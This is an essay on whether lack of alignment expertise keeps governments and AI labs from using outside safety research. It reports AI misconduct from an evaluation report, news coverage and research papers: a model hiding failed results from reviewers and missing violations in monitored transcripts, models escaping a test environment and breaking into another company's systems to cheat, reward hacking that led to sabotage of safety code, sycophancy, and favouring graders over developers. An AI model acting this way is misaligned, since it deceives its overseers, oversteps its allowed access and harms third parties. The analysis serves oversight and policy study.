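Some findings are easy to understand but expensive to apply. In July 2026 the British institute warned that cheap tests may understate how capable a model is at cyberattacks, because the result depends on how much computing power the tester uses. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes its researchers as writing that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An official with modest technical knowledge could use this warning to ask a developer how much it had spent on a test, but a centre with $10 million a year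 might not be able to afford to repeat the test at a higher budget.

The British institute has also found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, describes this as working with developers to find and fix weaknesses before the models are widely used. These cases are good evidence of the institute's skill, but they do not show the government using outside research in its own decisions, because the government produces the findings and companies apply them.

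### The letter of 29 November 2026

The best-documented case of technical advice reaching the top of a government is a four-page letter to the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, from the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is dated 29 November, and the government published it the next day.

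In their letter, De Zoete and Burnikell described how far AI companies already use AI to develop their next models. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) includes these figures and the longest quotations from the letter. De Zoete and Burnikell concluded that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months" (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026).

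On safety, they told Burnham that nobody knows how to ensure that a model always behaves as its developers intend. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. This is not a prediction that the techniques will fail. A training method that works well on today's models may keep working, but nobody can yet show that it will.

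The two parts of the letter combine into a larger worry that, if AI systems do more of the development, progress may speed up while people become less able to monitor it. The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that oversight and control could fall behind AI capabilities, and that the resulting harm could be serious.

Faisal also reports results from the institute's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it also saw the chain of thought, or written reasoning. That is discouraging for anyone who monitors models by reading their chain of thought. In 85% of runs, the model suspected it was being tested, so good behaviour in those runs is less reassuring.

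Writing such a letter takes considerable absorptive capacity, because someone has to run the evaluations, know the published methods and their weaknesses, and judge whether results on current models are likely to hold for later ones. The reader needs very little, because the institute has already acted as the Prime Minister's gatekeeper.

### What the letter changed

Burnham spoke to the House of Commons Liaison Committee on Monday 30 November. He quoted the directors' conclusion about oversight and said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

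Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four parts. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and said it would publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December.

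The letter was one of several possible influences on Burnham. On Saturday 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, he spoke to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. He asked them what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. Amodei had publicly called on governments in September to "pace the frontier". Burnham's office attributes his view that AI development might soon involve few or no people to conversations with both the institute and the lab leaders.

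A cyberattack had also forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, and that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He ordered an investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The government also promised to add to its cyber security bill a commitment to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services. These measures were clearly a response to the attack, and Burnham might well have taken them even if the institute had never written to him.

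The October funding came too early for the letter to have caused it. Hürriyet Daily News links the growing pressure on governments to security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Those incidents may have helped the institute's budget more than any research paper did.

The letter probably had the most influence on Burnham's warning about a tipping point, since he used its words. It is less likely to have produced the Cabinet committee or the proposed four-part international compact, because a government would struggle to design both overnight. Officials had probably prepared them before the letter's date, and the institute's staff may have influenced them through earlier conversations. In mid-2026 the institute's chief technology officer was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, which would have given technical findings another way to reach his office.

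This was mainly conceptual use. The institute's advice seems to have changed, or at least sharpened, how the Prime Minister thought about the problem, but he did not announce any binding rule for developers based on a particular finding. The use was probably partly symbolic too. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter on the afternoon of his appearance, when it would support plans he was already presenting, and a warning from the government's own scientists is harder to dismiss than one from a company that sells AI. The use would become direct if, for example, the new standards required tests that developers had not trained their models on and officials could trace that requirement to the institute's evidence.

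According to the letter, the best-staffed of the three bodies examined the available safety techniques and found no reliable evidence that they would be enough for much more capable models. If its directors are right, hiring more specialists would help a government understand and test for the problem, but would not give it a proven safety method to require.

### The July 2026 incident and the limits of the AI Act

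In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an evaluation. Stan describes the incident as the first documented case of an autonomous AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems.

Alignment researchers had long studied reward hacking, and an official who knew that work would have recognized the motive at once. The European Union was held back largely by legal limits, which more engineers in the AI safety unit would not have changed. The Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August, several days after OpenAI's confirmation. The AI Act also generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market.

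The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a developer has continuing duties for any model already on sale, including a duty to report serious incidents if the model poses systemic risk. A lawyer might argue that a test stops being exempt once it reaches another company's live systems. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which fits an unplanned escape poorly. Settling this question takes legal expertise more than knowledge of how models learn.

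Technical expertise could matter more in deciding whether to change the law. An exemption for testing makes sense if a model, like most products, can do little harm before its release. The July incident is strong evidence that this no longer holds for AI agents. Staff who understood why the models cheated could explain to legislators that the same might happen in other companies' tests, and help them write a narrower exemption that still let researchers experiment safely.

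## Research capacity across AI labs and the outside findings they have used

A lab can use an alignment finding without anyone's permission because it owns the model, the training data and the computers. Government bodies often lack this authority and access. If expertise limits the use of research, labs with many alignment specialists should use more outside findings than labs with few.

### Staff, skill and contact with model training

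The fullest comparison of labs is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June. Seven independent experts graded nine companies on how responsibly they develop AI. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai a D-. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. The grades also cover matters such as whistleblowing and military work, so they are a poor measure of absorptive capacity, but the evidence behind them is useful.

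The institute asked the companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta named teams without giving numbers. Only Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from using prompts to bypass a model's safeguards. There is therefore no comparable public count of alignment researchers at these labs.

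Published papers are the next best sign of a lab's research capacity. The index counts research that could help avert large-scale harm from misalignment or misuse. The table also shows what each lab does for outside safety researchers. Some labs release open weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and experiment on the model.

| Lab | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Papers since January 2025 | Help for outside safety researchers |
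|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 28 | Fellowships, mentoring, free credits for using its models |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | 16 | Mentoring, a research fund |
| OpenAI | 28 | 14 | Mentoring, free credits, $7.5 million for a British government fund |
| Meta | 9 | 4 | No mentoring or grants found |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | 3 | Open weights |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | Open weights, including versions from partway through training |
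| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | Open weights |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | None found |

A lab can have safety expertise without having any papers on the list, as Z.ai does with at least ten safety staff. But publishing habits alone can't explain the gap between 46 papers and none. The three labs that publish the most also do the most to support outside research. Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts this, though a stronger concern about safety could explain both the publishing and the support.

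General research skill is harder to compare. The best evidence is a lab's models, although these also reflect its money and computing power. By that standard, a lab can be highly skilled and still do little safety research. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding, yet DeepSeek has no papers in the index.

Evidence on how closely safety staff work with the people who train models is scattered:

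- **Anthropic** ran an alignment assessment while it was still training the Claude 4 models, the first time it had done so, according to *Teaching Claude Why*.
- **OpenAI** told the Future of Life Institute that it had found some released models whose training had accidentally graded their written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its intentions. It corrected the training process. Its researchers can evidently inspect and change training, but in this case they found the problem late.
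- **Google DeepMind** made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and did not mention them in the summary it published with the model.
- **Meta** has an alignment team inside Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds its models.
- **Alibaba** divides safety work between the team that develops its Qwen models and a company-wide security team.
- **xAI** showed "no evidence of a meaningful safety team", in the words of the Future of Life Institute. But xAI did not return the 2026 survey, so this is partly a judgement about how little it discloses.

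Anthropic seems best placed to use research, because it assesses models during training, when the results can still change the model. But these facts come mostly from the companies themselves and describe different things, so they do not support a full ranking.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, all from outside the large labs, published *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

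Four months later, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which reproduced the result and extended it beyond code. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Wrong answers in every subject produced broad misalignment. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced it in o3-mini, a reasoning model.

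They then used a sparse autoencoder to look for a cause inside GPT-4o. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful training. They strengthened each in turn to see which made the original model misbehave, and narrowed the list to ten. The feature with the strongest effect was active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

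This suggests that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pre-training, including villains. Training on bad advice would then strengthen its tendency to imitate villains, because imitating them makes bad advice more likely, and the model would show their other behaviour too.

The study also found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. That score rose only when about 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data was bad, so a lab could use the feature as an early warning. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%.

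OpenAI absorbed this finding quickly, and its staff clearly understood it well enough to extend it. Besides expertise, they had greater access to the model. Betley and colleagues could fine-tune GPT-4o only through OpenAI's commercial service, whereas OpenAI could examine the model's internals. Because the outside study had used OpenAI's own model, OpenAI also didn't have to wonder whether the result would transfer.

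The evidence for direct use is much weaker. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers prioritize checking data used near the end of training, but they do not report that OpenAI changed how it trains its products. They do describe conceptual use, writing that the work was "a positive update for us" on the usefulness of tools like sparse autoencoders.

They also acknowledge that this was a fairly easy test of those tools, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for. Rates of some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after the corrective training. The hidden misbehaviour in *Conditional misalignment* is another reason not to treat the 0.1% as proof of a cure.

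Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn have since applied OpenAI's approach to four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been well behaved. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The group could do this without access to GPT-4o because other developers had released their models' weights.

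### Inoculation prompting

Research on emergent misalignment also contributed to inoculation prompting, a method Anthropic has used in training Claude. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the behaviour the developer wants to avoid. For example, a model trained on programs that pass the one test shown but fail on everything else will learn to cheat. But if every request in the training data asks for a program that only passes the test, the model can match the examples by following instructions, so training pushes it less towards cheating in general. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

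Two groups published papers on inoculation prompting in October 2025. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) came from researchers at University College London, the Center on Long-Term Risk, McGill University and Britain's AI Security Institute. Daniel Tan had also worked on *Emergent Misalignment*.

In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the line "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They then tried three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated the broad misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code. The instruction had to describe the problem, as a very similar one that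 did not mention flawed code had no such effect.

The second paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), came from a programme in which Anthropic funds and mentors outside researchers. The team included staff from Anthropic and from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. They tested the method on four kinds of flawed data, which taught models to cheat on coding tests, agree with users' wrong answers, rely on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, or write abusive replies on Reddit. With a suitable instruction, the method reduced the bad behaviour in all four cases without much loss of the skill they wanted to teach. In one test, they trained a small Qwen model entirely on cheating solutions. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model became better at writing correct programs than it had been before training.

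The exact wording of the instruction sometimes mattered a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues list other limits in a blog post about the paper. A developer has to know in advance which behaviour to prevent, and the method sometimes made models more willing to follow harmful requests. They had also tested it only on fine-tuning with example answers, whereas labs rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

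Anthropic filled that gap a month later with *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues took a model with information about some ways to cheat and trained it on coding exercises that Anthropic had used for real models. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of trials. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated almost every time. Anthropic said it had been using the technique in production training, and recommended it as a backstop for cheating that gets past other defences.

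This is the best evidence of direct use among the labs, because a named method changed how a company trains its products. It is less clear that the method came from outside Anthropic. The two October papers were concurrent, and Anthropic staff helped with one. Wichers and colleagues credit Tan's group with the name "inoculation prompting", but Anthropic might have adopted the technique even if that group had never published. Anthropic did not publish a comparison of production models trained with and without the technique, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped Claude.

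*Conditional misalignment*, a later paper, reports that the method can leave problems behind. In its tests, GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" line still gave misaligned answers under several other background instructions, including harmless ones. A lab that adopted the method in 2025 would know to test for this only if it had kept up with the research.

### Removing harmful material from training data

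Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model in the first place. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to remove safeguards the developer added later.

For *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They filtered out training text that could help someone make a biological weapon, then tried to teach the models what had been removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards. Filtering caused no noticeable loss of unrelated abilities, but the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for example by a search tool.

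The Chinese lab Moonshot, which the *AI Safety Index* does not cover, did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot released the model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November.

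The model thus failed about twice as much of the test as it would have without filtering. But it is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored only 33%. Filtering may work less well for hacking than for biological weapons because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming, which a developer can't remove from a model that people buy to write code.

It is unclear whether Moonshot drew on *Deep Ignorance* or any other outside work. Filtering training data is a fairly obvious idea, and OpenAI had already used it. For gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025, OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for material on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to the model card. Moonshot might have followed OpenAI, read the academic work or thought of the idea itself. The case shows that a lab adopted a practice that outside research supports, but not that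 the research caused it, so it falls short of the standard of proof for direct use.

The case also concerns misuse more than alignment. Filtering limits how much a model can help a malicious user, but doesn't change how the model tends to behave. It would help with alignment only indirectly, since a misaligned model that is worse at hacking can do less damage.

### Whether machine-learning skill can replace alignment expertise

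Moonshot's filtering needed little specialist knowledge of alignment. Engineers at any frontier lab can build a classifier that recognizes a type of text, remove that text from a dataset and check whether a test score falls. So for findings like those in *Deep Ignorance*, general skill in machine learning can probably substitute for alignment expertise.

Inoculation prompting only requires adding a sentence to the training data, which is easy, and Wichers and colleagues published their code and a rule for choosing the sentence. The rule is to try several instructions on the model before training and pick the one that most often produces the bad behaviour. A competent engineer could do this in an afternoon. In the four settings where the rule worked, the correlation between how strongly an instruction produced the behaviour and how well it protected the model ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

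But the engineer would also need to know when the rule fails. It failed for the Qwen model that learned to cheat, because that model had not yet learned to follow instructions. Someone also has to decide which behaviours to protect against, and to look for misalignment that appears only under unusual prompts. That takes knowledge of how models have misbehaved elsewhere, which engineers can learn but do not need for most of their work.

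OpenAI keeps a version of GPT-4o that has no training to refuse harmful requests, and uses it for internal tests. In an OpenAI experiment, Wang and colleagues found that this model sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not asked about it. OpenAI had plenty of people who could build the model, but nobody had noticed this behavior until alignment researchers ran a wider set of questions.

Engineers without alignment knowledge are somewhat like Cohen and Levinthal's Pascal students, who still had to learn LISP. A lab full of strong engineers could probably become competent in alignment within months if it hired a few specialists to teach them and decide what to test. xAI and DeepSeek are therefore probably much closer than a government ministry to being able to use alignment research, even though neither company has published any safety papers on the index's list.

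Labs that release open-weight models also benefit from work outside their own staff, because outside researchers often experiment on models they can train freely. Wichers and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Mistral's Mixtral. An engineer at Alibaba can therefore see results on an Alibaba model, which leaves less doubt about whether the method will transfer. Some doubt remains because the models were small and old by frontier standards.

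### OpenAI's sycophantic update

A lab can have alignment expertise and still fail to use it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that caused ChatGPT to flatter users and agree with them too readily, even when they described harmful plans or false beliefs. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

Researchers had studied sycophancy for years. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found it in five AI assistants from three companies, including OpenAI. They traced it partly to human ratings. People sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, so a model trained to earn high ratings learns to agree. OpenAI also knew about the problem, and its published specification for its models already included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

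In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. This is close to what the 2023 paper would have led a reader to expect. The update did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had no score to weigh against the good results and released the update.

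In terms of the four stages, OpenAI had acquired and assimilated the research but had not built it into its decisions about releasing models, so it had potential capacity without realized capacity. Hiring more alignment researchers would probably not have prevented the mistake unless one of them had the job of turning known problems into release tests, or the authority to stop a launch. Commercial incentives may have mattered too, since users liked the flattering model in the trial.

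After the failure, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy to its release tests and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch. This fits Zahra and George's idea of a trigger, because the research had been available for at least 18 months and a public embarrassment led OpenAI to change its procedure within days. OpenAI later cited the withdrawal to the Future of Life Institute as an example of how quickly it can respond to incidents.

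Anthropic, which has published the most safety research of any lab in the index, has had a similar problem. After its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going outside the limits it has been given. More expertise might have helped Anthropic, because its tests missed a problem whose severity it had not anticipated. OpenAI mostly needed to use the expertise it had, since it left out a test for a well-known problem.

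### Joint studies

When a lab does research with an outside group, some of the usual obstacles disappear. The lab's staff helped produce the result, so they do not have to find it or work out an unfamiliar method from a paper, and they learn details that were never written down. The outside group gets access to models it could not otherwise study.

A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, depended on that access. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to satisfy whatever grades them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed.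 Later versions followed the grader's more often.

Outside researchers could not have run this experiment alone, because OpenAI does not release partly trained versions of o3. DeepSeek publishes some partly trained models, so an outside group could attempt a similar experiment on those. But DeepSeek's staff would learn the result only if they read the paper.

Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research worked together on *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 3 December 2026). The paper gives a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

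A hypothetical example shows why this could happen. Suppose a lab can run 1,000 practice attempts. If it divides them evenly among 10 kinds of exercise, a trick that works in only one kind has 100 chances to earn a reward. If it divides them among 100 kinds, the trick has only 10. A general habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn a reward in all 1,000 attempts either way, so variety increases its advantage over the narrow tricks.

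If the prediction is right, it matters a lot to labs, because they often add variety to training to make models more capable and reliable. *Teaching Claude Why* reported a small benefit from more varied exercises. The two results are compatible, because variety could reduce one kind of misbehaviour while encouraging another, but a lab would want staff who had read both.

Collaboration probably makes direct use of findings more likely, as it seems to have done among Dutch health officials. But labs choose their partners and topics, and are likely to join studies whose results they already want. For example, an OpenAI researcher who thinks reward-seeking is a serious problem might have tried to change the training anyway. Neither study is evidence that a lab has changed its training because of it, and the second came out only days ago.

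### What labs do not report

All this evidence has a serious selection problem. A lab has good reasons to announce a safety method it has adopted, but few reasons to mention the methods it read about and ignored. Suppose a lab's staff read 200 outside papers in a year, test 20 of the methods, adopt two and write about one. Readers of the published record would see only that one success, and could not tell this lab from one that read a single paper and used it.

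The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because a lab may use an outside method without disclosing it, either to keep an advantage over its rivals or because nobody has time to write it up. This makes xAI and the Chinese labs especially hard to judge, since they publish little about their safety work. That we know of no cases where they directly used outside research is only weak evidence that they ignore it.

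Researchers outside the labs also select which findings to report, because successful methods are easier to publish. The forum post *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* gives an example. Its author had wanted the inoculation prompting paper to include a harder dataset of realistic cheating, which causes deeper misalignment than the usual datasets, but none of the instructions they tried reduced the misalignment cleanly. A lab that read only the paper could easily expect too much of the method and blame its own engineers if the method failed.

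Three of the four cases are known because someone published a success, and the fourth because OpenAI's failure was too public to ignore. They show that well-staffed labs can absorb alignment research quickly and sometimes fail to act on it, but not how often either happens or whether labs with fewer specialists do worse.

A better study would start from the findings instead of the labs. Researchers could choose 20 outside results without knowing whether anyone had used them, then ask every lab whether it had tested each one and what it decided. The Future of Life Institute's survey would suit these questions, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return this year's survey, so it would probably miss several of the labs that matter most for the comparison. The European Commission could demand documents from the developers that sell models in Europe, if its small staff thought the question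 worth their time.

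## Whether in-house expertise is what limits direct use

The claim that missing expertise keeps organizations from using alignment research rests on four premises:

1. Using an alignment finding directly takes expertise.
2. The expertise has to be in-house.
3. Many governments and some labs do not have it.
4. If they had more of it, they would use more findings.

A funder who pays for specialists in order to get research used needs all four to be true.

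### Who makes the argument

Reuel and colleagues come closest to making the full argument that in-house expertise limits governments' direct use of findings. They cite 2017 figures in which fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government and over 65% went to companies. The figures are old, and they leave out people who join a government later in their careers, as the British institute's leaders did. Reuel and colleagues put equal weight on research, because many of the technical tools that AI laws depend on did not exist at the time of writing. They therefore do not claim that expertise alone would be enough.

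*Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von Knebel for the Quebec AI institute Mila, argues that almost all the expertise needed to govern advanced AI is inside the companies that governments want to regulate, and that regulators who fall behind cannot ask those companies critical questions. An October 2026 commentary in Federal News Network, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, calls for the US government to start rebuilding its expertise now.

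People can also treat governments' lack of expertise as a reason to let companies take the lead. A White House official seemed to do so in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), saying that companies have the most expertise in AI and that the leading ones need to agree among themselves on what they want.

All these writers discuss governments. The extension to labs comes from Cohen and Levinthal's theory, which they developed for companies in the first place.

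Most alignment findings take expertise to use directly, though some, such as adding tool descriptions to existing exercises, take little. Only some organizations lack this expertise. Britain's institute has far more specialists than the American centre, and labs also differ widely. The argument that a lack of in-house expertise limits direct use therefore depends mostly on whether outsiders could supply what is missing and whether more expertise would change what organizations do.

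### Contractors and outside evaluators

A government that cannot build a test can pay someone else to build it. In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published the first benchmark from its partnership with the American centre, CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help someone make either a useful substance or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as having a possible harmful use.

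Scale knew how to build good tests, while the government understood the risks and chose chemistry as the subject. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could easily do the same for other subjects, but that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. Fenkell has an obvious interest in winning more contracts, which makes his view that the customer must do the analysis more credible. Someone in the government has to decide whether 67% is alarming, which depends on whether the questions the models got right cover the steps that would stop an amateur.

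DualChem concerns misuse, but a government could commission an alignment test in the same way. It might pay for blackmail scenarios that no developer has seen, though its staff would have to specify and check them. Commissioning could also be too slow. Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025, 20 months before the first benchmark appeared, and some alignment findings go out of date much faster than that.

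A different problem is that auditors hired by the developer may not be qualified or independent. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define auditor qualifications or independence, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the problem is real. A firm might help design a company's safety controls and then audit them, or agree to leave the most serious risks out of the audit.

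A legal requirement does not solve this if its scope is wrong. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). The people who write such a law need to know which questions an audit should answer.

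The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, fund them through an opt-in fee on the industry, and assign them to audits. Developers could no longer choose the most lenient firm. One small team of specialists could also serve the whole government, which would be cheaper than hiring a team for every agency. But the government would still have to hire that in-house expertise, because the clearinghouse would need people who can tell a competent auditor from one who merely writes a convincing report.

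The Federation of American Scientists also gives a legal reason for relying on outsiders. It argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have newly constrained the independence and expertise of federal agencies. If so, an agency could lose much of the benefit of hiring excellent specialists.

Outside evaluators can do some of the work. METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident in July. But there are few such people, and many have worked with the companies they would be checking. Curi reports that critics have singled out METR staff for their ties to AI companies, although METR says it takes no money from frontier labs. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that former lab employees are well suited to the job.

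### Ready-made evaluation software

Software can replace much of the skill needed to run a test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) comes with scripts that run several published safety benchmarks on a dozen models. Two of the benchmarks, AgentHarm and AgentDojo, run on Inspect, the British institute's framework. An engineer with no background in alignment could probably get scores from these scripts within days.

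Interpreting the scores is harder. The paper compares how the benchmarks rank the same models. If one benchmark ranks a model near the top and another ranks it near the bottom, an official cannot use the software to determine which result matters for a decision. Someone has to read the tasks and work out what each benchmark measures.

Tests also become less useful as they spread. Fenkell told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, doing well on them without improving in general. He argued that governments need their own tests that models have never seen. His argument promotes DualChem, but it is consistent with what Kutasov and colleagues found when they trained Claude on test-like scenarios. Shared software is therefore most useful for running private tests, but writing a good one takes the expertise that the software was supposed to replace.

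### AI assistants

AI assistants could be a much better substitute, because they can explain a paper, write the code and run the experiment. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on whether they can reproduce research. It tested four AI agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, the researchers chose one central result in advance, then gave the agent the paper, any material its authors had released, and enough computing time to reproduce the result.

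The agents' success depended heavily on what the authors had released. The middle column gives each group's share of the 687 papers the researchers could classify. Most of the rest had no experiment to reproduce or relied on material the researchers could not get.

| Material released | Share of papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 33% | 41% |
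| Code and data, but no weights | 44% | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 13% | 15% |

The agents' failed attempts used only 29% of their computing time budget on average, so a lack of computing time did not stop them. The most common error, in 63 of the 400 runs, was writing out a whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A user with a little research experience might prevent that by telling the agent to check each step, and such a user would be much easier to find than an alignment specialist.

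These rates probably understate what the best agents can do now. Salunkhe and colleagues tested three open-weight models and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, but no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They note that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an easier benchmark in which agents rerun code that is known to work. The papers covered machine learning in general, so the rates for alignment research could be higher or lower.

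A user also has to know whether the agent succeeded. Salunkhe and colleagues treated each agent's final report as a set of unverified claims and had a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, trace every number back to the run that produced it. A run scored zero if the agent had copied the number from the paper. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts mostly agreed with those of human graders. An official could use a second AI model in the same way, which would reduce the need for a human expert, but someone would have to know that the report needed checking.

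Reproducing a result is also easier than finding out whether it holds elsewhere, which a lab needs to know before it changes its own training. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. In its 39 tasks, agents test claims from the social and behavioural sciences without being given the new data they need. In an alignment version, an agent would take a method that worked on Claude and determine whether it worked on another company's model.

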